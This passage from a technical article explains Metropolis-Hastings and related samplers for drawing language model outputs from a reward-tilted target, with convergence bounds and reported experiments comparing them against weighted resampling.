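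Because the exponent is a sum over positions, the sampler can draw all the new tokens in parallel and normalise the proposal one position at a time. It then computes the gradient at the candidate to get the reverse probability, which it needs to compute R. A companion method, Gibbs with Langevin (GwL), uses a similar formula at one position and never proposes the current token.

Could one avoid the acceptance step by making h very small? Du and colleagues answer this for targets whose log-probability is a quadratic function of the embeddings. Without the acceptance step, the stationary distribution of p-NCG does approach the target as h goes to zero. But the mixing time grows exponentially:

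t_mix(ε) ≥ (a exp(b/h) − 1) log(1/(2ε))

The positive constants a and b depend only on the target. Halving h squares the exponential factor, so a factor of a thousand becomes a factor of a million. Because different tokens are a fixed distance apart, a small h penalises even the shortest move so heavily that the chain almost never leaves its current text. The bound applies to the uncorrected proposal, so it doesn't show how fast the corrected samplers mix. It also assumes a log-quadratic target, and real language models are not log-quadratic.

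Du and colleagues then ran the samplers on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They compared each chain's energy with the average energy of 2,000 ordinary samples from the model. The corrected samplers reached that average, while MuCoLa's energy fell, then settled at a different value. Matching the average energy is necessary for convergence but far from sufficient.

In a second test, the task was to generate text about a given type of food from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, with a classifier's log-probability as the reward. p-NCG combined with GwL produced text about the requested type in 99 per cent of cases, as judged by a separate classifier. The text's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable it is under the language model, was 5.2, close to the unguided model's 5.1. SVS succeeded in 92 per cent of cases, but its text had a perplexity of 13.9. FUDGE, which reweights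 tokens from left to right using a trained predictor, had a perplexity of 5.6 but succeeded in only 30 per cent of cases.

This is decent evidence that the correction helps, although each method generated only 140 sentences of 20 tokens. Perplexity under the language model is also part of the energy the samplers were designed to lower, so it is not an independent test of fluency. The combined sampler's sentences also had a less varied vocabulary, with a distinct-word ratio of 0.20, compared with 0.40 for unguided GPT-2.

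The method requires more of a modern reward model than suffix resampling does. The reward has to be differentiable with respect to the base model's token embeddings, which is awkward when the reward model uses a different tokenizer. The method can't use a closed model behind an API.

### Choosing where to cut

Suffix resampling needs no gradients, but it requires a way to choose where to cut the text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues compare several ways for text that must obey a grammar. Their target is the base model restricted to valid texts, which is equivalent to a tilt with reward 0 for a valid text and minus infinity for an invalid one. They generate candidates with a constrained decoder that blocks every token the grammar forbids and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

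This rescaling distorts the distribution, and the acceptance step corrects the distortion. Let Aᵢ be the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens at position i. The decoder divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by Aᵢ at each position, so the base model's probability for a complete valid text equals the decoder's probability times the product of all the Aᵢ. For a full rewrite, R is this product for the new text divided by the product for the old one. The chain therefore tends to leave texts in which the base model gave the allowed tokens little total probability.

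When only the suffix changes, the acceptance ratio must also include the probability of choosing the cut. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues test a uniform cut, a "priority" cut that favours positions where the model's next-token distribution has high perplexity, and a "restart" that always rewrites everything. For the priority cut, the perplexity at the cut depends only on the tokens that the sampler keeps, so it is the same in both texts and cancels. This leaves the sum of the perplexities over all positions in y divided by the same sum for y′. If all positions were equally uncertain, this would equal |y|/|y′|, the length factor for the uniform cut.

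They ran the samplers with Llama-3.1-8B on 36 problems that involved writing formal expressions or parse trees. After ten steps, the estimated KL divergence was lower than with the constrained decoder alone by a factor of 2.1 for the uniform cut, 2.4 for the priority cut and 5.1 for the restart. The estimate compares the samples with the unrestricted base model, which adds an unknown constant, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the factors. The restart, which rewrites everything, gave the best result even though it discards whatever the chain has found so far.

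The variants ranked differently in a practical test. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated 100 test files per method and gave them to a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by mutating files and running software on them. On the SQLite database engine, the fuzzer executed 33.7 per cent of the code's branches within an hour when it started from files made by ten steps with the priority cut, against 28.3 per cent with files from the constrained decoder. For an XML parser the figures were 12.8 and 10.7 per cent. On SQLite, the variants closer to the target by KL divergence had slightly lower coverage, so the best approximation to a target need not give the most useful outputs.

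### Drawing several candidates per step

An ordinary step gives the chain only one chance to move. Multiple-try Metropolis draws K candidates and chooses among them. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, use it for the power distribution with K = 5. All the candidates share the same cut and prefix. Each gets a weight w_j, which is its ordinary ratio R against the current response, and W is the sum of these weights. The sampler selects candidate j with probability w_j/W and moves to it with probability

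min(1, W / (W − w_j + 1))

The 1 in the denominator is the weight of the current response relative to itself. With a single candidate, the expression reduces to min(1, R).

In the four-response example with β = 1 and fresh candidates, a chain at D has a 12 per cent chance of moving in an ordinary step. If a multiple-try step draws A twice, B twice and C once, the weights are 0.050, 0.050, 0.135, 0.135 and 0.368, and the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of moving. Five ordinary steps would give the chain a 47 per cent chance of leaving D at least once. The multiple-try step therefore mostly saves time, because a GPU can generate the five candidates in parallel.

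Guo and colleagues compared multiple-try steps with single-candidate steps using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model solved 75.4 per cent with multiple-try steps and 72.4 per cent with single-candidate steps. The difference is 15 problems in one run, and some of it may come from the extra text generated for five candidates. The paper also reports that its method runs up to 12.6 times faster than ordinary power sampling, but this speedup comes largely from skipping passages where the model has little uncertainty.

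Guo and colleagues' sampler is approximate because it prefers cuts near uncertain tokens but omits the ratio of cut probabilities that exact sampling requires. With single candidates, restoring this factor changed the logarithm of the acceptance ratio by less than 0.1 in two-thirds of steps, and the changes averaged almost zero. But in 1.4 per cent of accepted steps, the reverse move was impossible, which violates detailed balance outright. When the sampler rewrote only the current block of text, a statistical test on average log-likelihoods could not distinguish its outputs from those of ordinary power sampling, although equal likelihoods would not prove that the two distributions are equal. When it could go back to earlier blocks, its outputs had higher likelihoods. Guo and colleagues regard this as a beneficial sharpening, since accuracy was often higher as well, but it is still a departure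 from the stated target.

### Letting a judge make the accept decision

All of these samplers need a number for the reward. People and language models often find it easier to say which of two responses is better, and a different acceptance rule can use such comparisons directly. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) traces it to Barker, who proposed it in 1965 for calculations in plasma physics. Hastings later extended it to asymmetric proposals. Barker's rule accepts a candidate with probability

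R / (1 + R)

To check detailed balance, let F = π(y) q(y′|y) and G = π(y′) q(y|y′), so that R = G/F. The probability of being at y and moving to y′ is F × G/(F + G). Swapping y and y′ exchanges F and G, which leaves this probability unchanged.

When the base model writes every candidate from scratch, R = exp((r′ − r)/β), and the acceptance probability becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(r′ − r)/β))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of pairwise preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers one option is a logistic function of the difference between the two options' scores. If a judge's choices follow this model with scores r/β, the sampler can show the judge the current response and the candidate and keep whichever one the judge picks. The chain then converges to π without anyone having to compute a reward.

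The idea comes from psychology. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) describes an earlier method, Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between a current item and a new one, and the resulting chain shows which items the participant associates with a category. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) replaces the participant with GPT-4, which chooses between colours. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) has a model compare two generated images that differ in one setting. The latter two papers randomise the order of the options in case the model favours one position.

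These studies use symmetric proposals, which are as likely to go from one item to another as to go back. A chain with such proposals would converge to a distribution proportional to exp(r/β), without the base model. Proposing fresh candidates from the base model restores its probability p to the target distribution. If suffix resampling chooses the cut uniformly, R also contains the length factor |y|/|y′|, which a judge's choice does not account for. One solution is to draw the cut from a fixed distribution over positions and keep the current response if the position lies beyond its end, so that the cut probabilities cancel.

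Barker's rule accepts a proposal with probability R/(1 + R), so it moves less often than the usual rule, which accepts with probability min(1, R). When two responses have equal rewards, Barker's rule accepts half the time, while the usual rule always accepts. Peskun proved in 1973 that the usual rule is optimal, but the loss from using Barker's rule is limited because its acceptance probability is always at least half that of the usual rule.

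The judge's choices also determine β, so the developer no longer sets it directly. β is small if the judge nearly always picks the better response and large if the judge often picks the worse one. The developer can strengthen the tilt by asking the judge to make the same comparison k independent times, and repeating the round until all k answers agree. If the judge prefers the candidate with probability P on each query, the candidate then wins with probability P^k/(P^k + (1 − P)^k), which is Barker's rule with β/k in place of β.

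All of this depends on the judge following the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) addresses real comparisons that do not fit this model. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.9, and the base model gives all three responses the same probability. No reward can produce these preferences. The chain still converges, but by symmetry it gives each response probability 1/3, the same result as if the judge decided every comparison by a coin toss.

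*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) constructs a different chain for such cases. From the current response y, the chain draws the next response y′ with probability proportional to p(y′) exp(u(y, y′)), where u measures how strongly the judge prefers y′ to y. If u is a difference of rewards, a single step gives an exact sample from the tilted target. Otherwise, the chain converges at a rate that depends on how far the preferences depart from any consistent ranking. However, every step requires sampling from a tilted distribution, which is the original problem.

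### How far to move

Small edits keep most of the current response, so the sampler accepts them often if they come from a good proposal. But many small edits are likely to be accepted only if they are made together. Suppose one response mentions Paris and later France, and an equally probable one mentions Rome and Italy instead. To get from one to the other, a sampler that edits one token at a time has to pass through a text that puts Rome in France or Paris in Italy. If that text's log-probability under the target is 10 nats lower, a sampler with a symmetric proposal accepts the first edit about once in 22,000 attempts. Small edits also save less computation than their size suggests, because the sampler usually has to rerun the reward model on the whole response after each one.

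A rewrite can change both words at once, but it can also make the rest of the response worse. If a response has ten sentences, and the base model independently has a one-half chance of writing each one at least as well as the current version, a full rewrite will be at least as good in every sentence only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Rewriting only the last two sentences succeeds once in four attempts, but cannot fix a mistake in the first sentence.

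The best distance depends on how closely the proposal resembles the target. Restarting probably worked well in the grammar experiments because most of the constrained decoder's outputs were plausible under the target. The best distance also changes during a run. Du and colleagues found that p-NCG changed several tokens at once while the text was random. Once sentences had formed, it changed at most one token per step, and about 15 per cent of its proposals changed nothing, so they switched to GwL for the later part of the run.

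A sampler can also combine short and long moves throughout, choosing between them at random with fixed probabilities. If each kind of move satisfies detailed balance, so does the mixture. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* samples colours this way, drawing one proposal in ten from anywhere in the colour space so that the chain can jump to regions that small steps would take a long time to reach.

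## How many steps are needed if each proposal is a new response?

An independence sampler is a Metropolis-Hastings chain in which the base model generates every candidate from scratch. The candidates don't depend on the current response, so a GPU can generate them all in parallel, and running the chain on their rewards then takes almost no time. The number of responses therefore determines the compute needed. Exact convergence rates are rare for Metropolis-Hastings algorithms, as *Convergence Rate of Multiple-try Metropolis Independent sampler* (2021) notes. The independence sampler is an exception because its acceptance rule depends on each response only through a single number, its weight.

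### The largest weight

The weight of a response is the ratio of its target probability to its base probability:

w(y) = π(y)/p(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z

The weight w(y) has an average of 1 over responses from the base model. The sampler accepts a candidate y′ with probability min(1, w(y′)/w(y)), the rule given earlier for fresh candidates. Let W = exp(r_max/β)/Z be the largest weight, and let y* be a response with this weight.

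Suppose that the chain is at y*. No candidate has a larger weight, so the chain accepts y′ with probability w(y′)/W. The base model proposes y′ with probability p(y′), so the probability of proposing and accepting it is

p(y′) × w(y′)/W = π(y′)/W

Adding this up over all responses shows that the chain accepts with probability 1/W, and that an accepted response has exactly the distribution π. From then on the chain keeps that distribution, because π is stationary. Until then it stays at y*. After n steps the total variation distance from the target is therefore

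(1 − π(y*)) × (1 − 1/W)ⁿ

A chain that starts from any other response is also within (1 − 1/W)ⁿ of π after n steps. The weight of its current response is at most W, so it accepts a candidate y′ with probability at least w(y′)/W. Each step is therefore equivalent to drawing from π with probability 1/W and otherwise making a move that leaves π unchanged. Mengersen and Tweedie proved this bound in 1996. *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* (Wang, 2020) showed that 1 − 1/W is the exact long-run convergence rate and that, for a finite set of responses, the rate is the same from every starting point.

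In the four-response example, W is 20.086/3.428 = 5.86. Each step multiplies the bound by 0.829, so the bound falls below 0.01 after 25 steps. The mixing time of 15 steps for a distance of 0.05 comes from the more precise formula, with y* = D and π(D) = 0.293.

In 1996, Liu found every rate at which such a chain's error can decay. The error is a sum of components, and each component shrinks by a constant factor per step. These factors are the chain's rejection probabilities at the different responses. In the example they are 0.829 at D, 0.622 at C and 0.316 at B, and the chain never rejects at A. The component that shrinks most slowly corresponds to the response where the chain is most likely to reject a proposal and stay.

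For large W, reaching a distance of ε takes about W log(1/ε) steps, or 4.6W for ε = 0.01. Since Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the base model's average reward, W is at most exp((r_max − r̄)/β). If no response scores more than 5 points above the average and β is 1, W is at most 148 and about 680 steps are enough for ε = 0.01, however many tokens the responses have. W is also at most 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of getting the top reward. If the reward only records whether an answer is correct, and the base model is right 5 per cent of the time, W is below 20 for every β.

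W can also greatly overstate the number of steps needed. Suppose a response has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and a weight of a million. A chain that starts there takes about a million steps to leave. But the target gives that response a probability of only 10⁻⁹, and a chain that starts from an ordinary draw of the base model will almost certainly never reach it. Leaving it out would have no noticeable effect on the samples.

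The bound is still the best possible guarantee, though. Kurennoy and colleagues consider every rule that draws M responses from the proposal and returns one of them, including rules with access to all the probabilities. No such rule can guarantee an error below (1 − 1/W)^M on all problems whose largest weight is at most W. The hard case is a group of responses that has a total base probability of 1/W but almost all of the target's probability. All M draws miss this group with probability (1 − 1/W)^M, and then no rule can return a response from it. A Metropolis-Hastings chain that uses its M draws as one starting point and M − 1 candidates achieves this bound without needing the value of W.

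### When the weights have no upper limit

If W is infinite, the argument above gives no useful bound on the error, and Mengersen and Tweedie showed that the error cannot shrink by a constant factor per step. W can be infinite when response length and reward are both unbounded. A length limit makes W finite, but W may still be far larger than any practical number of steps. In that case, the theory of unbounded weights may describe the run better.

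*On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error using a condition on how often large weights occur, instead of the largest weight. If the k-th power of the weight has a finite average under the proposal for some k above 1, the total variation distance after t steps decays as t^−(k−1). The paper also gives an example where the error falls no faster than this, apart from logarithmic factors.

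For a reward model, k depends on β. Suppose that the probability of a base response scoring above x falls off as exp(−6x). The k-th power of exp(r/β) then has a finite average only if k is below 6β. At β = 1, the error falls almost as fast as t⁻⁵, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes about 2.5 times as many steps. With a stronger tilt, β = 0.5, the error falls almost as fast as t⁻², and the same reduction takes about ten times as many steps. At β = 1/6, the normaliser Z is infinite, so there is no target distribution to sample from.

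### The typical cost

A more realistic estimate comes from the responses that the target usually produces, instead of the single response with the largest weight. The average of log w(y) over responses from the target is

Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y)) = KL(π‖p)

If log w is usually close to this average, the base model produces typical target responses about exp(KL(π‖p)) times less often than the target does. The sampler therefore needs about that many proposals to have a fair chance of getting one.

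Chatterjee and Diaconis turned this into a theorem about importance sampling, which estimates averages under a target by weighting draws from another distribution. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit bounds. For a reward tilt, the theorem applies to the estimate of Z obtained by averaging exp(r/β) over n responses from the base model. Below, K is KL(π‖p), t is any positive number, and probabilities are over responses drawn from the target.

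- With n = exp(K + t) responses, the average relative error of the estimate is at most exp(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > K + t/2).
- With n = exp(K − t) responses, the probability that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of the true Z is at most exp(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ K − t/2)/(1 − δ).

So with too few responses, the estimate is noisy, and it is almost always too low because the responses that contribute most of Z are missing.

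Both bounds are useful only if log w is rarely far from K. This condition fails for the earlier target in which a one-in-a-million response has half of the probability. That response has a weight of 500,000 and the others have weight 0.5, so exp(K) = 500, but a set of 500 draws has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it. Even in better-behaved cases, the rule is meant "at logarithmic scales" (*Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals*, 2022). It predicts the logarithm of the budget, so the budget itself can be wrong by a factor of 10 or 50.

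### Gaussian rewards

The divergence has a simple formula if the rewards of the base model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(r/β) and normalising gives another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and mean m + σ²/β. The normaliser is Z = exp(m/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

log w = (r − m)/β − σ²/(2β²)

Under the target, r − m averages σ²/β. Substituting this gives

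KL(π‖p) = σ²/β² − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²)

The number of responses needed depends on the ratio σ/β, which is also the number of standard deviations by which the tilt raises the average reward. Raising it by k standard deviations takes roughly exp(k²/2) responses, which is about 2 for k = 1, 90 for k = 3 and 270,000 for k = 5.

The same assumption gives the acceptance rate once the chain has reached its target. By detailed balance, the chain moves up in reward as often as it moves down. It accepts every candidate with a higher reward, so the overall acceptance rate is twice the probability that a candidate scores higher than the current response. The candidate's reward has mean m and the current one has mean m + σ²/β. Their difference has mean −σ²/β and standard deviation σ√2. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the acceptance rate is

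2Φ(−σ/(β√2))

This is 48 per cent for σ/β = 1, 3.4 per cent for σ/β = 3 and 0.04 per cent for σ/β = 5.

Faria and Smith adjusted β until QAlign accepted about half of its candidates. If each candidate is a new response and rewards are Gaussian, the formula gives σ/β = 0.95 at an acceptance rate of one half, so the target's average reward is less than one standard deviation above the base model's. This figure does not apply directly to QAlign, which rewrites only part of the response. But a developer who tunes an independence sampler to accept half of its candidates is choosing a mild tilt, for which a few responses are enough.

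Longer responses need more steps if σ grows with length. If a reward model's scores are equally spread out for long and short responses, length makes no difference. For the power distribution, σ/β equals α − 1 times the standard deviation of the base model's log-probability, and this standard deviation usually grows with length. A standard deviation of 10 nats and α = 4 would give σ/β = 30 and require e⁴⁵⁰ responses. The Gaussian formula is unreliable so far into the tail, but even e⁴⁵ responses would be too many to generate.

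### A limit on every selection rule

It is natural to ask whether a better rule than Metropolis-Hastings could manage with fewer responses. A short argument by Kurennoy and colleagues shows how little room there is. A rule that returns one of M responses can return y only if the base model wrote it, and the probability that y is among M draws is at most M p(y). If π(y) is larger than that, the rule has to fall short of the target at y. Adding up the shortfalls gives

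total variation distance ≥ Σ max(0, π(y) − M p(y))

For Gaussian rewards this sum has a closed form, which gives the figures below.

| σ/β | exp(KL(π‖p)) | Smallest possible error with about that many responses | Fewest responses that could bring the error to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 5 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.38 | 5,700 |
| 5 | 270,000 | 0.42 | 420 million |

So a sampler needs roughly exp(KL(π‖p)) responses before it begins to work. Sampling accurately takes many more, and the gap widens as the tilt gets stronger.

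Kurennoy and colleagues describe this gap exactly in the limit of strong mismatch. Their critical-budget theorem applies to a sequence of problems in which log w, under the target, has a centre d and a spread s that grows without limit. The budget M also grows, so that log M is approximately d + bs for some fixed number b. The smallest error that any selection rule can achieve then approaches 1 − Ψ(b), where Ψ is the limiting distribution function of (log w − d)/s. Metropolis-Hastings and weighted resampling both reach this limit. For Gaussian rewards, d is KL(π‖p), s is σ/β and Ψ is Φ. A budget of exp(KL(π‖p)) gives b = 0 and an error near one half. Reducing the error to 16 per cent requires b = 1, which multiplies the budget by exp(σ/β), or 148 when σ/β is 5.

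The theorem covers every rule that returns one of the drawn responses, including best-of-n and rules that use full knowledge of both distributions. A better selection rule therefore can't avoid the exponential number of draws. Avoiding it requires changing how the candidates are generated.

Kurennoy and colleagues illustrate the effect of length by joining independent copies of their earlier two-token example. Each copy adds 0.032 nats to the divergence of the target from the decoder that combines next-token probabilities. With 500 copies, or 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 16.1 nats. After about ten million complete responses, the error is still near one half, and reducing it to 16 per cent takes about three billion. So many responses are needed because every correction is postponed until the response is finished. Correcting the first token of each copy before going on makes this target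 easy to sample from, with a number of model evaluations proportional to the length.

### Metropolis-Hastings against weighted resampling

Given M responses from the base model, weighted resampling returns one of them with probability proportional to its weight. An independence sampler can use the same M responses by starting at the first and treating the other M − 1 as candidates. Neither method samples exactly from the target when M is finite. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for every M, the independence sampler's output distribution is at least as close to the target as that of weighted resampling.

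"Close" here covers a whole family of measures, the f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of μ from π is

Σ π(y) f(μ(y)/π(y))

Different choices of f give the total variation distance, the KL divergence in either direction and the chi-square divergence. For all of these, Metropolis-Hastings is strictly closer whenever M is at least 2 and the proposal differs from the target. Since the objective J equals its maximum minus β KL(μ‖π), Metropolis-Hastings also achieves at least as high a value of J.

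The proof compares the two methods using the same random numbers. Each response j gets an independent number U_j, uniform between 0 and 1. Returning the response with the largest w_j/U_j produces the same output distribution as Metropolis-Hastings. Returning the one with the smallest −log(1 − U_j)/w_j produces the same output distribution as weighted resampling. Whenever the two rules pick different responses, the Metropolis-Hastings rule picks the one with the larger weight. Both methods return high-weight responses too rarely, because M draws contain too few of them. Metropolis-Hastings returns them more often than weighted resampling does, but never more often than the target distribution would.

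In the four-response example at M = 2, Metropolis-Hastings is only slightly closer to the target than weighted resampling, with a total variation distance of 0.286 compared with 0.304. The difference can be much larger when the weights are similar. Suppose there are just two responses, equally likely under the base model, and one has twice the weight of the other. With five draws, the error is 0.0007 for Metropolis-Hastings and 0.031 for weighted resampling. Each further draw reduces the Metropolis-Hastings error by a factor of 4, while the error of weighted resampling falls only in proportion to 1/M. Verdun and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the error of soft best-of-n, another name for weighted resampling by a reward, falls no faster than 1/√M. Kurennoy and colleagues use this same pair of responses to refute that lower bound.

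If every candidate is a new response, grouping candidates into multiple-try Metropolis steps never brings the output closer to the target than processing the same number one at a time. An independence sampler can already generate all its candidates in parallel, so multiple-try steps don't offer any advantage.

The theorem's conditions are easy to break in practice. The chain must start from a draw from the proposal. A chain that starts from a greedy response, made by always taking the most probable token, still converges, but the theorem does not cover it. The number of draws must also not depend on their outcomes. Take two equally likely responses with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so that the target gives the better one a probability of 2/3. Suppose the sampler stops if its first draw is the worse response and otherwise takes one Metropolis-Hastings step. It then returns the better response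 with probability 3/8, which is further from the target than the 1/2 it would get by always returning its first draw. With a fixed number of draws, each additional draw raises J by no more than the previous one did.

The result also applies only to the distribution of a single returned response. To estimate an average under the target, such as the average length of an aligned response, one can instead use importance sampling, which takes a weighted average over all the draws. Deligiannidis and colleagues cite a general result that the variance of this estimate is, in the long run, no higher than that of an average over the states of the Metropolis-Hastings chain. For a single selected draw, they themselves find, "in some generality", that the chain is less biased than weighted resampling.

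### Exact tests on small problems

Kurennoy and colleagues used specialist models, each trained for one goal, in their experiments instead of a reward model. The target was the weighted product of the specialists' probabilities for complete responses, and the proposals came from a decoder that combines their next-token probabilities. Up to a constant factor, the weight of a response is then the product of the decoder's normalising constants at each token, which the decoder computes anyway. The main theorem does not depend on where the weights come from, so it also applies to a reward tilt with the base model as the proposal.

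In the first tests, three artificial models generated responses of 3 to 10 tokens from a vocabulary of four tokens. There were few enough possible responses to list them all and compute the target exactly. The researchers also chose rewards that made the product exactly a reward-tilted distribution with β = 1. A single Metropolis-Hastings step removed 70 to 95 per cent of the average KL divergence from the target, depending on the setting. With nine responses, Metropolis-Hastings had a lower average divergence than weighted resampling in all five settings. In three of them, its average divergence with nine responses was lower than that of weighted resampling with 51.

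The next table gives estimated total variation distances for one problem from each of three settings. The estimates include sampling noise of about 0.002.

| Method | Six tokens | Six tokens, more concentrated models | Ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | 0.238 | 0.516 | 0.302 |
| Metropolis-Hastings, nine responses | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Weighted resampling, nine responses | 0.030 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
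| Highest weight of nine responses | 0.472 | 0.215 | 0.412 |

Always returning the response with the highest weight worked worse than making no correction in two of the three problems. The weights correct the proposal's probabilities, and always choosing the highest one overcorrects.

Metropolis-Hastings was closer to the target than weighted resampling on all 23 problems. On 17 of them, it also had the lowest estimated error in a comparison that included sequential Monte Carlo and replica exchange. Sequential Monte Carlo grows several partial responses in parallel and resamples them by weight, while replica exchange links chains that have different targets. Sequential Monte Carlo was clearly better on one problem with concentrated models. The responses had at most ten tokens, which gave the weights little chance to spread out, so these tests probably favour methods that correct only finished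 responses.

Kurennoy and colleagues also made exact comparisons with trained models. They used two adapters of the small model Gemma-4-E2B, one trained for accuracy and one for brevity, on 50 GSM8K questions. To keep the calculation feasible, they limited continuations to four tokens, with eight possible tokens at each position. Starting from halfway through an answer, with the adapters weighted equally, the decoder's average KL divergence from the target was only 0.0013 nats. With two responses, Metropolis-Hastings removed 96.8 per cent of this divergence and weighted resampling removed 76.0 per cent. With nine responses, the average advantage of Metropolis-Hastings was at most 0.00017 nats in every setting, and in two of the six settings a single question accounted for about 98 per cent of that advantage. The theorem's ordering held, but the difference was too small to matter for continuations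 this short.

### Results with full responses

Nobody can compute a sampler's distance from the target for full responses. Kurennoy and colleagues instead derived a lower bound on how much a sampler reduces the KL divergence from the target, compared with the decoder. For M responses, the bound is the expected value of the logarithm of their average weight minus the average of the logarithms of their weights. The bound is the same for both samplers, so it cannot show which is closer to the target.

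They evaluated the bound on all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, again with an accuracy specialist and a brevity specialist, and with up to 17 responses per answer. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on accuracy, the average improvement at 17 responses was at least 0.74, 1.64 and 1.33 nats, with simultaneous 95 per cent confidence. So the correction brings the output closer to the product, but the remaining distance is unknown.

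The effect on the answers was modest and almost the same for both samplers. With equal weights and 17 responses, each sampler raised accuracy from the decoder's 88.9 per cent to 90.2 per cent and shortened the average answer from 292 tokens to 264. Across all weights and budgets, the samplers' accuracy differed by at most 0.14 percentage points, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. Three responses gave most of the gain. In a separate timing test on one GPU, generating three responses in parallel tripled the number of generated tokens but increased the average waiting time by only 16 to 20 per cent. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and is not designed to sample from the product, reached 91.3 per cent over the same 17 responses.

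The acceptance rates help explain why the samplers agreed. With equal weights, the chain accepted 41 per cent of its candidates over 16 steps. If the logarithms of the weights were Gaussian, a long-run rate of 41 per cent would correspond to a σ/β of about 1.2, at which a few responses are enough to come close to the target. The actual weights need not be Gaussian, but there is no sign of a mismatch so strong that 17 responses would be far too few. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that independent responses are enough for a strong tilt.

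The second experiment used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Kurennoy and colleagues trained one specialist model for each goal. Two reward models generated the training preferences and also scored the results. At 17 responses, the guaranteed improvements were smaller, at 0.06, 0.28 and 0.16 nats for weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on helpfulness. Metropolis-Hastings lowered the helpfulness score by 0.08 to 0.11 and raised the harmlessness score by 0.04 to 0.09. The weighted sum of the two scores fell at two of the three weights and showed no clear change at the third. Again, Metropolis-Hastings and weighted resampling had no distinguishable difference in weighted score at any of the weights.

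The score can fall even when sampling succeeds. The product favours responses on which the specialists agree, and even with perfect specialists it maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so the raw reward can fall while the objective rises. But trained specialists are not perfect, and the product equals the distribution tilted by the weighted sum of the rewards only if they are.

Kurennoy and colleagues prove that even if every specialist comes arbitrarily close to the best value of its own objective, the product of the specialists can be arbitrarily far from the optimum for the combined reward. The product can concentrate on a response to which each specialist assigns low probability, where errors barely affect any one specialist's objective. In another construction, the true tilt favours one group of responses and the product of the trained specialists favours another, while the decoder treats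 the two groups equally. Every additional candidate then brings the sampler closer to the product and further from the reward-tilted target.

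## How many steps are needed if only part of the response is rewritten?

Suffix resampling can build a good response in stages, by keeping a good opening while the model samples new endings, whereas an independence sampler has to find a good response in a single draw. But suffix resampling can also keep a bad opening for a long time. The conductance and the spectral gap are standard measures of how easily a chain leaves a set of responses.

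### Conductance and the spectral gap

A chain mixes slowly if it rarely leaves a region that holds much of the target's probability. Let S be a set of responses whose total target probability π(S) is at most one half, and suppose that the current response is a random draw from the target restricted to S. The escape probability of S is the chance that the next response lies outside it:

esc(S) = Σ π(y) P(y → outside S) / π(S), with the sum over the responses y in S

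The conductance of the chain is the smallest escape probability of any such set.

A low conductance forces slow mixing. If the chain starts from a draw of the target restricted to S, it crosses out of S on any given step with probability at most esc(S). After n steps it is still inside with probability at least 1 − n × esc(S), whereas the target gives S only the probability π(S). The total variation distance is therefore at least

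1 − π(S) − n × esc(S)

Since π(S) is at most one half, the chain needs at least 1/(4 esc(S)) steps to come within 1/4 of the target. In the four-response example with fresh candidates and β = 1, the hardest set to leave contains only D and has an escape probability of 0.121. The formula gives a lower bound of 6 steps for a distance of 0.05, and the true mixing time is 15 steps.

The spectral gap describes the same difficulty as a rate. Any chain with detailed balance has error components like those of the independence sampler, and the gap γ is 1 minus the largest of their per-step factors in absolute value. In the example it is 0.171. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, use it to analyse a chain that rewrites one sentence at a time. They bound the total variation distance after n steps by

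½ √χ² × (1 − γ)ⁿ

Here χ² measures how far the starting distribution is from the target. If the chain starts from the base model and rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, χ² equals exp(σ²/β²) − 1. About (σ²/(2β²) + log(1/(2ε)))/γ steps are then enough to bring the chain within a distance ε of the target. With σ/β = 3 and ε = 0.05, this is about 6.8/γ steps.

The spectral gap is at most twice the conductance, so a bottleneck always makes the gap small. Rejections also shrink it. Ponde and colleagues prove that if a chain accepts every proposed rewrite with the same probability, its gap is proportional to that probability. Conversely, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses a lower bound on conductance to prove exponential convergence for a random walk on the tree of partial responses.

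### When an early choice decides the reward

Suppose a response has T tokens and the choice that matters falls within the first b. A cut chosen uniformly at random reaches that choice with probability b/T. With b = 10 and T = 1,000, the sampler needs 100 proposals on average to revisit the choice. Each proposal generates about 500 tokens, so 100 proposals generate as much text as 50 full responses. The model may then make the same choice again, or the sampler may reject the result. Faria and Smith acknowledge that successive responses in QAlign share everything before the cut, which limits how fast the chain explores.

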